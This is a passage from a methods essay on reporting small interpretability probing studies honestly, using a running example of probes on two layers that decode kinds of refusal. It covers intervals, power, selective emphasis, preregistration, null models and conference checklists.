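| Inconclusive | The 95% interval includes 0, and the 90% interval extends beyond 5 or −5 | A leads by 10 points on 60 sentences (−1 to 21) |

Practical equivalence comes first because an interval can exclude zero and still lie within the equivalence bounds, as in the 5,000-sentence example. The 90% interval comes from the equivalence test described earlier.

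In the running example, only the comparisons with the baseline show a difference that matters, and they do so even if the effective sample size is 20. The comparison between the layers is inconclusive, both overall and for changes of subject.

A study planned for 80% power may still not show that a difference matters. If A's true lead is exactly 5 points, 625 sentences will typically give an interval of about 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the result is a difference of uncertain size. With the same sample size, the true lead would have to be about 10 points for an 80% chance of showing that the difference matters.

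Vasishth and Gelman describe a similar method that uses a range predicted by a theory instead of a range around zero. For example, one model of reading predicts a speed-up of 9 to 36 milliseconds. If the estimate's interval lies entirely inside this range, it supports the model. If it lies entirely outside, it contradicts the model, and if it partly overlaps, the result is inconclusive. This method suits probing studies that test a numerical prediction, but most probing studies predict only which layer should do better.

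Comparing two results by whether each passed a threshold can mislead. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) required probes to beat a baseline by an AUC of at least 0.05. The lead was 0.055 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.049 in a 4-billion-parameter model, so only the larger model passed. This doesn't show that the models differ, because the two leads are only 0.006 apart. A claim that they differ needs an interval for the difference between the leads.

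### Rewriting four sentences

| Faulty sentence | Better version |
|---|---|
| "A encodes the concept better." | "Probe A classified 48 of 60 test sentences correctly and probe B 42, a lead of 10 points (95% interval −1 to 21). We can't say which layer makes the five kinds of refusal easier to decode." |
| "There was no difference between the layers." | "The test didn't detect a difference (p = 0.15), but A's true lead could be as large as 21 points, and 5 would matter." |
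| "There was a trend towards significance." | "A was right on 9 of the 12 sentences on which the probes disagreed, which is weak evidence in its favour (exact p = 0.15)." |
| "A limitation is that n is small." | "With only 8 changes of subject, we could not have detected any plausible difference between the layers on this class, so we draw no conclusion about it." |

The phrase "encodes better" makes a claim about the model, but the evidence is only a difference between two scores. The better version describes what the probes did and limits the conclusion to what can be decoded.

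Reporting an inconclusive result as "no difference" presents it as equivalence, which *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* counts as a form of spin. Calling the study well powered doesn't fix this unless the paper states what size of effect it could detect. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe can read an option that a model considered but didn't choose. It describes its null result as "not underpowered" because 293 pairs met a sample-size criterion set in advance, but the number of pairs alone doesn't show how small an effect the test could have found. The paper is more careful about the cause, saying that the information may have been inaccessible in the activations or the probe may have failed to read it.

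The phrase "a trend towards significance" is misleading because it implies that more data would make the result significant. Adding 60 new sentences to the researcher's 60 would make the combined result significant only about one time in ten if the layers are equally good, and about one time in three if A's true lead is 5 points.

The label "directional" can have the same fault. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports an effect of 0.12 standard deviations from 100 pairs. It calls the comparison underpowered and says the result should count as "directional". But the standard error is about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.32, and the data don't establish the direction of the effect.

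Readers can't tell from a bare "n is small" which claims are affected. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) does better by explaining that some of its tasks have about 80 test examples, made from 10 inputs, each written in 8 templates. But it calls gaps of at least 20 points "robust at this sample size". If results for the same input correlate at 0.5, those 80 examples carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error around an accuracy near 50% is plus or minus 23 points. A 20-point gap on one such task is therefore not robust, though a pattern that recurs across many tasks may be.

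### A paper that calls its own result underpowered

*ORION* (2026) trains small transformers with extra information about the intermediate steps of a task and uses probes to examine the results. In one comparison across three random seeds, the extra information raised accuracy by 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. The paper reports that the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 1.0 point and that five seeds would be needed, and concludes that "the seed-level comparison is underpowered and we do not rely on it".

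This flag is nearly complete. It includes the number of independent units, an estimate, a detection limit, a verdict and a remedy, and it limits what the paper claims. According to the paper, tests on 1,000 individual examples have much more power. But those tests compare only the particular models that were trained, so they can't show how the method would do with new seeds.

The flag omits a confidence interval, and its figures are too optimistic. The detection limit of 1.0 point matches a normal approximation, which doesn't work for three observations. With a t-test, the 95% interval is about −0.7 to 2.3 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.0 points, and detecting a true effect of the observed size would take about seven seeds. The verdict stays the same, but the recommended five seeds would probably still be too few.

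*Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026), which includes layer-by-layer probes, describes all its three-seed comparisons as "directional, seed-level evidence rather than hypothesis tests". It explains that consistency across seeds means only that no seed contradicts the sign. That explanation makes the label much more useful, because a reader can work out that three seeds would agree on the sign by chance a quarter of the time.

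### Where to put the flag

An abstract has room for the verdict and one interval. The researcher could write: "Probes on both layers decoded five kinds of refusal far better than a constant answer. Sixty test sentences were too few to rank the layers (difference 10 points, 95% interval −1 to 21)." If the abstract mentions A's lead, it should include the interval.

In a table, the flag works best as extra columns, so that nobody can copy the estimate without seeing its uncertainty:

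| Comparison | Test sentences | Result | 95% interval | Minimum detectable difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and a constant answer | 60 | B leads by 37 points | 24 to 47 | 17 points | Difference that matters |
| A and B, all classes | 60 | A leads by 10 points | −1 to 21 | 16 points | Inconclusive |
| A and B, changes of subject | 8 | 6 and 4 right | Not calculated | None | Inconclusive |

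*Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) has a similar layout, with sample size, estimate, interval, minimum detectable effect and power side by side. However, the power values closely follow the p-values, so they seem to have been calculated from the observed effects, which would mean the power column adds nothing.

An "underpowered" column can have the same problem. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much prompt wording affects language models that grade text, marks a result as underpowered if its minimum detectable effect is larger than the effect it found. By the usual formula, this includes every result with a p-value above about 0.005. The label would describe the study's design instead if it compared the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect that matters, which the paper sets at 0.02. The paper still correctly concludes from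 its table that a small estimate from an underpowered comparison "is not evidence of a small effect".

A warning that applies to a whole table or figure should go in the caption, so that people who look only at the table or figure still see it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail silently, has a table of four null results with differences of 0 to 3 points. According to the caption, the tests are underpowered for effects below about 17 to 23 points, and "null results cannot be interpreted as equivalence".

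In a figure, the researcher should plot A's lead over B with its interval instead of separate bars for A and B. A shaded band from −5 to 5 would let readers judge the result themselves. She could also print the number of sentences under each class and use hollow markers for classes too small to test.

Line plots of many layers need particular care because readers notice the highest line. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) plots how well probes on several models predict the skill of language learners. The text includes the caveats that two of the models differ significantly at only one of the tested layers, and that the best model changes so irregularly between layers that no overall winner can be named. Shaded intervals around the lines would show this uncertainty in the plot itself.

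### The dispute over the word "significant"

Vasishth and Gelman think that sorting results into "significant" and "not significant" does more harm than good when power is low, partly because of the exaggeration described earlier, which also appears in their simulations of reading experiments. When power is high, they accept significance as one source of information but still want researchers to focus on the estimate and its uncertainty.

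They consider two practical objections to flagging weak findings. One is that it might make researchers too cautious. They reply that overconfident claims are far more common. The other is that journals might reject papers without a decisive conclusion. They concede that this sometimes happens, but say that editors and reviewers are becoming more open to uncertainty. One of their examples is a published paper which says that a theory "may have some weak support".

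The best argument for thresholds is that a rule set in advance stops researchers from deciding afterwards what counts as success. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested whether a probe predicts a model's correctness better than the model's own stated confidence after a user tries to mislead it. The probe led by 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Because the researchers had fixed their criteria beforehand, they had to report that the hypothesis failed, and they labelled nearly everything else in the paper exploratory. Without those criteria, they could easily have written that the probe "tended to predict better".

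Some defenders of thresholds want to lower the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005, a proposal Vasishth and Gelman mention alongside another to abolish significance testing. The stricter rule would reduce false positives but make small studies even less useful. With 12 discordant sentences, the researcher could reach 0.005 only if all 12 favoured the same probe.

The two sides disagree more about how to label results than about which results to report. A researcher can decide in advance when she will make a claim and still report every estimate with its interval. If she calls a result "significant", she should name the test and give the p-value so that readers don't take the word to mean "important".

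Dropping the word would still leave cut-offs between the four verdicts. If one of the three discordant sentences that favoured B had favoured A instead, A's lead would have been 13 points, with an interval of about 2 to 24, and the verdict would have changed from "inconclusive" to "a difference of uncertain size". The interval should always appear beside the verdict because a single sentence can change which verdict applies.

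## Reporting rules that limit selective emphasis

A well-worded flag only helps if readers see it. The researcher could call her comparison of layers inconclusive in an appendix but open her abstract with A's 25-point lead on changes of subject. Every number would be correct, but most readers would conclude that A's layer is better.

### What counts as selective emphasis

A paper emphasises results selectively if people who read only its title, abstract and main figures would be more confident of a favourable conclusion than people who studied all its results. Intent isn't part of the definition, because a researcher may honestly find the largest gap the most interesting.

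| Practice | Are the numbers true? | Does the paper include all the results? | Does their prominence match the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No | Either | No |
| Omission | Yes | No | No |
| Selective emphasis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legitimate focus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every paper has to put some results first. The choice is legitimate if the researcher made it for a reason unrelated to how the results came out, or if the full results support the same conclusion.

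Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the researcher's results by class are:

| Class | Sentences | A right | B right | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 20 | 18 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Excuses | 14 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Delays | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Counter-offers | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes of subject | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A paper may report the best layer's score in the headline and put the full sweep in an appendix. Whether this is selective depends on the claim. If the paper claims only that some layer carries the information, it should show the best layer, with a correction for the number of layers. If the headline presents that layer's accuracy as an estimate of what the layer can do, or calls the layer the place where the model stores the concept, the emphasis is selective, because the score is partly luck. An appendix doesn't fix this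 for people who never open it. A reader commenting on Reiter's *Please follow the rules for ARR/ACL papers* (2026) adds that people may cite an appendix without realising that it wasn't part of peer review. Writing "best of 32 layers" beside the score, along with the median layer's score, would fix most of the problem.

If a researcher drops counter-offers after finding that A has no lead on them, A's lead rises from 10 points to 11.5, its macro-averaged lead rises from 10.4 to 13.0, and the exact p-value falls from 0.15 to 0.11. Leaving counter-offers out of the paper entirely is omission, while mentioning them in a footnote and reporting the 13-point lead in the abstract is selective emphasis. The researcher could defend dropping the class because it has only 8 sentences, but by the same reasoning, they would have to drop changes of subject, which also has 8 and favours A. A minimum class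 size above 8, set in advance, would have excluded both.

Three hand-picked sentences that probe A classifies correctly and probe B doesn't would be accurate examples, but they would suggest that such sentences are typical. Only 9 of the 60 sentences are like this, so three drawn at random would all be of this kind about once in 400 tries. Hand-picked examples are fine for explaining what a counter-offer is, as long as the paper doesn't present them as evidence about the probes.

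### Separating planned from exploratory claims

The simplest rule is to label each claim confirmatory if the researcher planned the test before seeing the results, and exploratory if she didn't. This prevents her from presenting a pattern she noticed afterwards as a prediction. The labels add a few words, and she may have to call her most striking result exploratory. The argument for the rule is based on the logic of p-values rather than on experiments.

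Researchers can easily misapply labels to their own work. Preregistration makes the labels checkable, because the researcher deposits a dated plan of her hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. With registered reports, reviewers also judge the introduction and methods in advance, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researcher follows the plan. This stops journals from selecting favourable results.

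*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. This 52-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so sampling error can't explain it. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports more often for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible, but not proven, that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both contributed to the gap.

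Evidence for preregistration without advance review is weaker. Among 193 preregistered psychology studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without preregistration. However, more of the preregistered studies included a power analysis (55% against 23%), and their median sample was nearly twice as large (216 against 116). Better planning may be the larger benefit for small probing studies, because a researcher who has to report power in advance will notice if it is as low as 0.08.

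A dated plan is less convincing in probing than in most psychology. The model already exists and a probe takes minutes to train, so the researcher could have seen the results before writing the plan. She can make the plan more credible by registering it before she writes the test sentences, or by asking a colleague to keep the test labels until she has trained both probes.

Mahale's study of circuit discovery shows that preregistration can be quick. He fixed his decision rules on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August. He also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and logged each deviation, noting whether he had decided on it before or after seeing the affected result.

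Mahale's preregistered comparison turned out to be misleading. In it, the circuits led to conflicting statements more often than random circuits did. Mahale then found that this difference came from circuit size. When he compared circuits of the same size, the random circuits led to conflicting statements more often. He reported both results and explained why he trusted the second. A preregistered plan should therefore allow extra analyses, as long as researchers report which ones they added later.

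### Reporting every result and counting every analysis

Full tables of every layer and class show how unusual the best result is. Researchers often omit results when nobody requires full reporting. In one set of psychology studies whose questionnaires could be compared with the published papers, about 40% of studies didn't fully report their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes they had measured. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be significant.

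Complete tables are easy to include when papers are published online. NeurIPS (2026), for example, limits the main text to nine pages but doesn't count appendices. The tables prevent omission better than they prevent selective emphasis, though, because researchers still choose which results go in the abstract.

A table also can't show analyses that the researcher left out, so readers need a count of everything the researcher ran, including failed runs and abandoned settings. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), written for a language technology conference, already lists the exact number of training and evaluation runs among the items to report, along with the method and criterion for choosing among settings.

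More than half of the combinations Mahale ran gave no circuit. The share lost ranged from 0.3% for one evaluation metric to 78% for another, so a metric that made up a quarter of the design supplied 52% of the surviving results and dominated the averages. Readers couldn't have known this if he hadn't reported how many combinations failed under each metric.

Counting probes is easy if a script logs each one it trains, but reconstructing the number months later is guesswork. The count alone can also overstate how extensive the search was when the layers are closely related, so the log should list the analyses as well as their number.

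Random sampling limits selective emphasis in examples, as full tables do in scores. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a proposal discussed below, recommends evaluating on random or complete slices of data and reporting negative cases to guard against cherry-picking. But purely random examples can be uninformative. Five sentences drawn at random from the researcher's 60 would include no disagreement between the probes about 31% of the time. She could instead draw at random within each of the four groups (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong) and print the size of each group. The probes disagree on only 12 sentences, so she can print all of those.

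### Releasing predictions so that others can pool them

Reporting only the accuracies of two probes leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare them. If probe A got 48 of 60 sentences right and probe B got 42, the number of discordant sentences (those only one probe got right) could be anywhere from 6 to 30. The exact p-value would be 0.03 if these split 6 to 0 in A's favor, and 0.36 if they split 18 to 12.

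Readers can check a probing result for selective emphasis if the paper includes a small file with one row per sentence, listing the sentence, its request, its class and each probe's prediction. They can also use the file to check the split, account for related sentences and recalculate the result with any one class left out. If the file includes each probe's numerical scores, they can calculate AUC too.

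The file also makes small studies more useful because their data can be pooled. The ten invented teams described earlier had 8 changes of subject each, far too few to test, but together they have 80. If the probes disagree on 20% of them, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 14 percentage points, whereas one team's data can't detect any difference at that power.

The true difference may vary between studies, for example because teams define a change of subject differently. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by giving each study the weight

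w = 1 / (SE² + τ²),

where SE is the study's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true difference across studies. With τ = 0, the interval for A's pooled lead was 1.4 to 8.6 points. If τ is 5 points, it widens to about 0.2 to 9.8. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such methods, together with standard effect sizes, preregistration and shared records of activations, so that interpretability findings can accumulate.

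Pooling corrects the bias from missing results only if teams share their files regardless of what they found. Released test sentences may end up in the training data of later language models. A researcher worried about this can release the predictions immediately and share the sentences only on request.

### The dead-salmon workflow

The paper that found signs of sentiment in an untrained network also proposes a way to report interpretability results. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network, and measures its error as

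L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q), with q drawn from μ.

Here e is the explanation, μ describes which questions matter and how often they come up, and D measures the size of each error. For a probe, a question is "What is this sentence's label?", and L(e) is the share of sentences that the probe would misclassify.

The workflow has six steps, which the researcher could apply as follows:

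1. State the target, including the inputs, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. She compares linear probes on two layers by their accuracy on replies to everyday requests.
2. Report how badly the best explanation fits. Probe A misclassifies 20% of the test sentences and probe B 30%.
3. Check whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if it doesn't, report all those that remain. Both layers are still candidates for the better one.
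4. Report the uncertainty, which for A's lead is the interval from −1 to 21 points.
5. Test the claim against null models, such as networks with random weights or shuffled labels. She hasn't done this yet.
6. State the scope, including whether the claim is descriptive or causal. Hers describes what probes can decode from one model.

The third step is the most useful against selective emphasis because it requires researchers to list every layer the data can't rule out, which stops them from presenting just one as the main finding. The paper asks researchers to take the commitments on null models, uncertainty and scope literally, but treats the mathematical notation as an optional planning aid.

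The framework requires researchers to disclose their choice of target, but it doesn't stop them from choosing one that makes their favourite explanation score best. If a researcher defined her target as "replies other than counter-offers", readers could see the restriction, but they would need a dated plan to tell whether she had introduced it after seeing the scores.

### What 20 null runs can do

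The paper argues that null tests are practical even for large models. Most don't require retraining the network, several need at most one extra pass of the data through it, and bootstrapping can reuse stored activations. The 20 runs needed for a p-value below 0.05 therefore take little compute.

That is correct, but 20 runs give less power than a larger number because the trained network has to beat all 20. If scores from null runs follow a normal distribution and the trained network scores 2 standard deviations above their average, it will beat all 20 about 63% of the time. With 100 runs, up to four may match or beat it, and the test succeeds about 92% of the time. Twenty runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for one planned test, though a null result from so few needs caution. For the researcher's five classes, a Bonferroni correction would require at least 99 runs.

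### The exemption for exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. This is sensible, since researchers who had to run null models for every idea would try fewer ideas and might miss some useful ones.

Labeling a study exploratory still leaves room for selective emphasis. A researcher could scan 32 layers, put the best one in her title and not mention that the study was exploratory until page 8. She could also wait for the results before choosing the label, calling the study a test if p is 0.03 and an exploration if p is 0.15.

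Three conditions would close most of the gap while leaving researchers free to explore. Work should count as exploratory unless a dated plan shows otherwise. Exploratory papers should be exempt from the rules on testing but not those on reporting, so they should still include the full table and the number of analyses. If an abstract mentions an exploratory result, the same sentence should include the word "exploratory".

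### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences require authors to complete a checklist. According to *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 NeurIPS checklist had a single line on statistics, about whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2023, the question also covered other information about statistical significance. The checklist is still mandatory in 2026. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of compute that error bars would require.

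Random seeds are a poor example of a source for error bars in small probing studies. In Hai and Li's datasets, AUC varied much less between seeds than it would between samples of sentences. A researcher could compute error bars from seeds, truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether they reported error bars, and still show less than half of the uncertainty.

ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors complete when they submit a paper for peer review, is more specific:

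| Topic | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Sample size | The number of examples in the training, validation and test sets, because a small difference may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one |
| Error bars | Summary statistics, with Clopper–Pearson intervals as one suggestion, and whether a result is a maximum, an average or a single run |
| Search for settings | All results of the search, even those that didn't lead to the best score, and the dataset used for choosing |
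| Limitations | Strong assumptions, such as independence, and how far the results depend on them |

If authors counted the choice of layer as a setting, the third row would already require them to report the full sweep. The checklist doesn't require power, a minimum detectable difference or the number of independent examples in each class, so a study with 60 sentences from 12 requests could comply fully without disclosing its main weakness, the small number of independent examples.

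ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to penalise papers for honesty about limitations, which removes one motive for hiding weak results. A paper can't be rejected just for answering "no" to a checklist question, but it can be rejected for systematically leaving out explanations.

There is little evidence about how well authors comply. Even for human annotation, a major topic of the ACL checklist, it is unclear whether the checklist has improved reporting. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that, starting with that conference, accepted papers would include their completed checklists as an appendix. This should make compliance easier to measure, because anyone can compare the answers with the papers.

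Conferences also influence which results researchers submit. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but its 2026 reviewing guidelines require the result to be surprising, to matter to the field and to include analysis that goes deeper than reporting a failed experiment. This standard is fair for a full paper, but it excludes an inconclusive comparison submitted on its own.

### A proposal for continuous review

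*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes creating such a place. It starts from a dispute over how a small network had learned to perform mathematical group operations. Two peer-reviewed studies gave conflicting explanations, and a third later found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results, partial results and criticism, and where others can comment or continue the work at any time. The second is a set of guidelines that users propose, debate and revise as evidence accumulates. The third is software that links each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it. If the researcher's claim about two layers assumed 60 independent sentences and someone showed that they provided only as much information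 as 20 independent ones, the software would lower its rating of the claim and alert anyone following it.

To encourage contributions, the platform would give each user a public record of reviews, replications and corrections, much as programmers have a record of their code. It would also let people remain anonymous.

A platform like this could reduce omission, since all ten teams in the pooling example could post their results, including the nine that were not significant. It would do less to reduce selective emphasis, because users would still decide which posts to recommend, and surprising results attract attention. The proposal's table of pitfalls would also need additions, as its entry for probing covers mistaking correlation for causation but not small samples.

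The platform's main weakness, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge, is that it has no users yet. They plan to test interest with surveys and workshops. They point to reporting standards in other fields, such as one from 2001 for experiments that measure gene activity, but these precedents don't show that a volunteer platform would attract enough work to be useful. Mahale presents his study as an answer to their call and offers a stricter rule for evidence that companies file with regulators, under which at least 80% of all defensible analyses must reach the same conclusion. In his data, 41% reached the most common one.

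### Do the rules slow the field down?

Recht doubts that more rules make better science. He finds the single question of 2021 reasonable but sees the later additions as one research culture's attempt to stifle a more successful one. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he argues for only one requirement, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. He also agrees with a colleague who finds preregistration valuable but wouldn't make it compulsory.

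The worry about speed is partly justified, because registered reports add a round of review before the work begins, and the model under study may be out of date by the time that review ends. Interpretability researchers also still disagree about what a good explanation is, so detailed standards could entrench the wrong methods. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and that users should be able to remove any that prove arbitrary.

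Others argue that an explanation is validated well enough if it helps engineers steer a model. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define what counts as steering well and check it on realistic cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model and no measure of uncertainty.

Box-ticking is the more serious problem, as when a paper meets a requirement for error bars by reporting only variation across seeds. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. It would also help to ask questions that require a number, such as "How many independent test examples does your smallest class have?", instead of "Did you report error bars?", which encourages a simple yes. A reviewer who sees an answer of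 8 would know to ask about the small sample.

These rules can be adopted separately, since some take much more work than others. A log, a full table and a file of predictions take perhaps an afternoon and fit Recht's preference for openness, so they can reasonably be expected from every probing study. Preregistration makes sense for claims that researchers present as tests, and registered reports for the few questions on which a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

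### A one-page template

This is how the researcher could complete a one-page report to go with her paper:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of two layers makes five kinds of refusal easier to decode with a linear probe? |
| Planned in advance | Both layers, a difference of interest of 5 points and the exact McNemar test on all classes together. No public registration |
| Exploratory | The comparisons within each class |
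| Test data | 60 sentences written for 12 requests: 20 plain refusals, 14 excuses, 10 delays, 8 counter-offers, 8 changes of subject |
| Analyses run | Six comparisons between the layers (one overall, five by class), and one comparison of each probe with a constant answer |
| Exclusions and changes of plan | None |
| Main result | A 48 right, B 42 right. A leads by 10 points (95% interval −1 to 21, p = 0.15). Interval about −9 to 29 if results within a request correlate at 0.5 |
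| Every class, A and B right | Plain refusals 18 and 16, excuses 11 and 10, delays 8 and 7, counter-offers 5 and 5, changes of subject 6 and 4 |
| Detection limit | 16 points at 80% power, if the 60 sentences are independent and the probes disagree on 20% |
| Null models | Both probes clearly beat a constant answer (33%). Randomized networks and shuffled labels not yet tested |
| Verdict | Both layers carry decodable information. Their ranking is inconclusive |
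| Scope | One model and replies like these. No claim that the model uses the information or learned it in training |
| Examples | All 12 sentences on which the probes disagree, in the appendix |
| Files | Sentences, request numbers, labels, both probes' predictions and the log of analyses |

She can fill in the first three rows before training either probe. If she emails them to a colleague that day, she will have a dated record of her plan.
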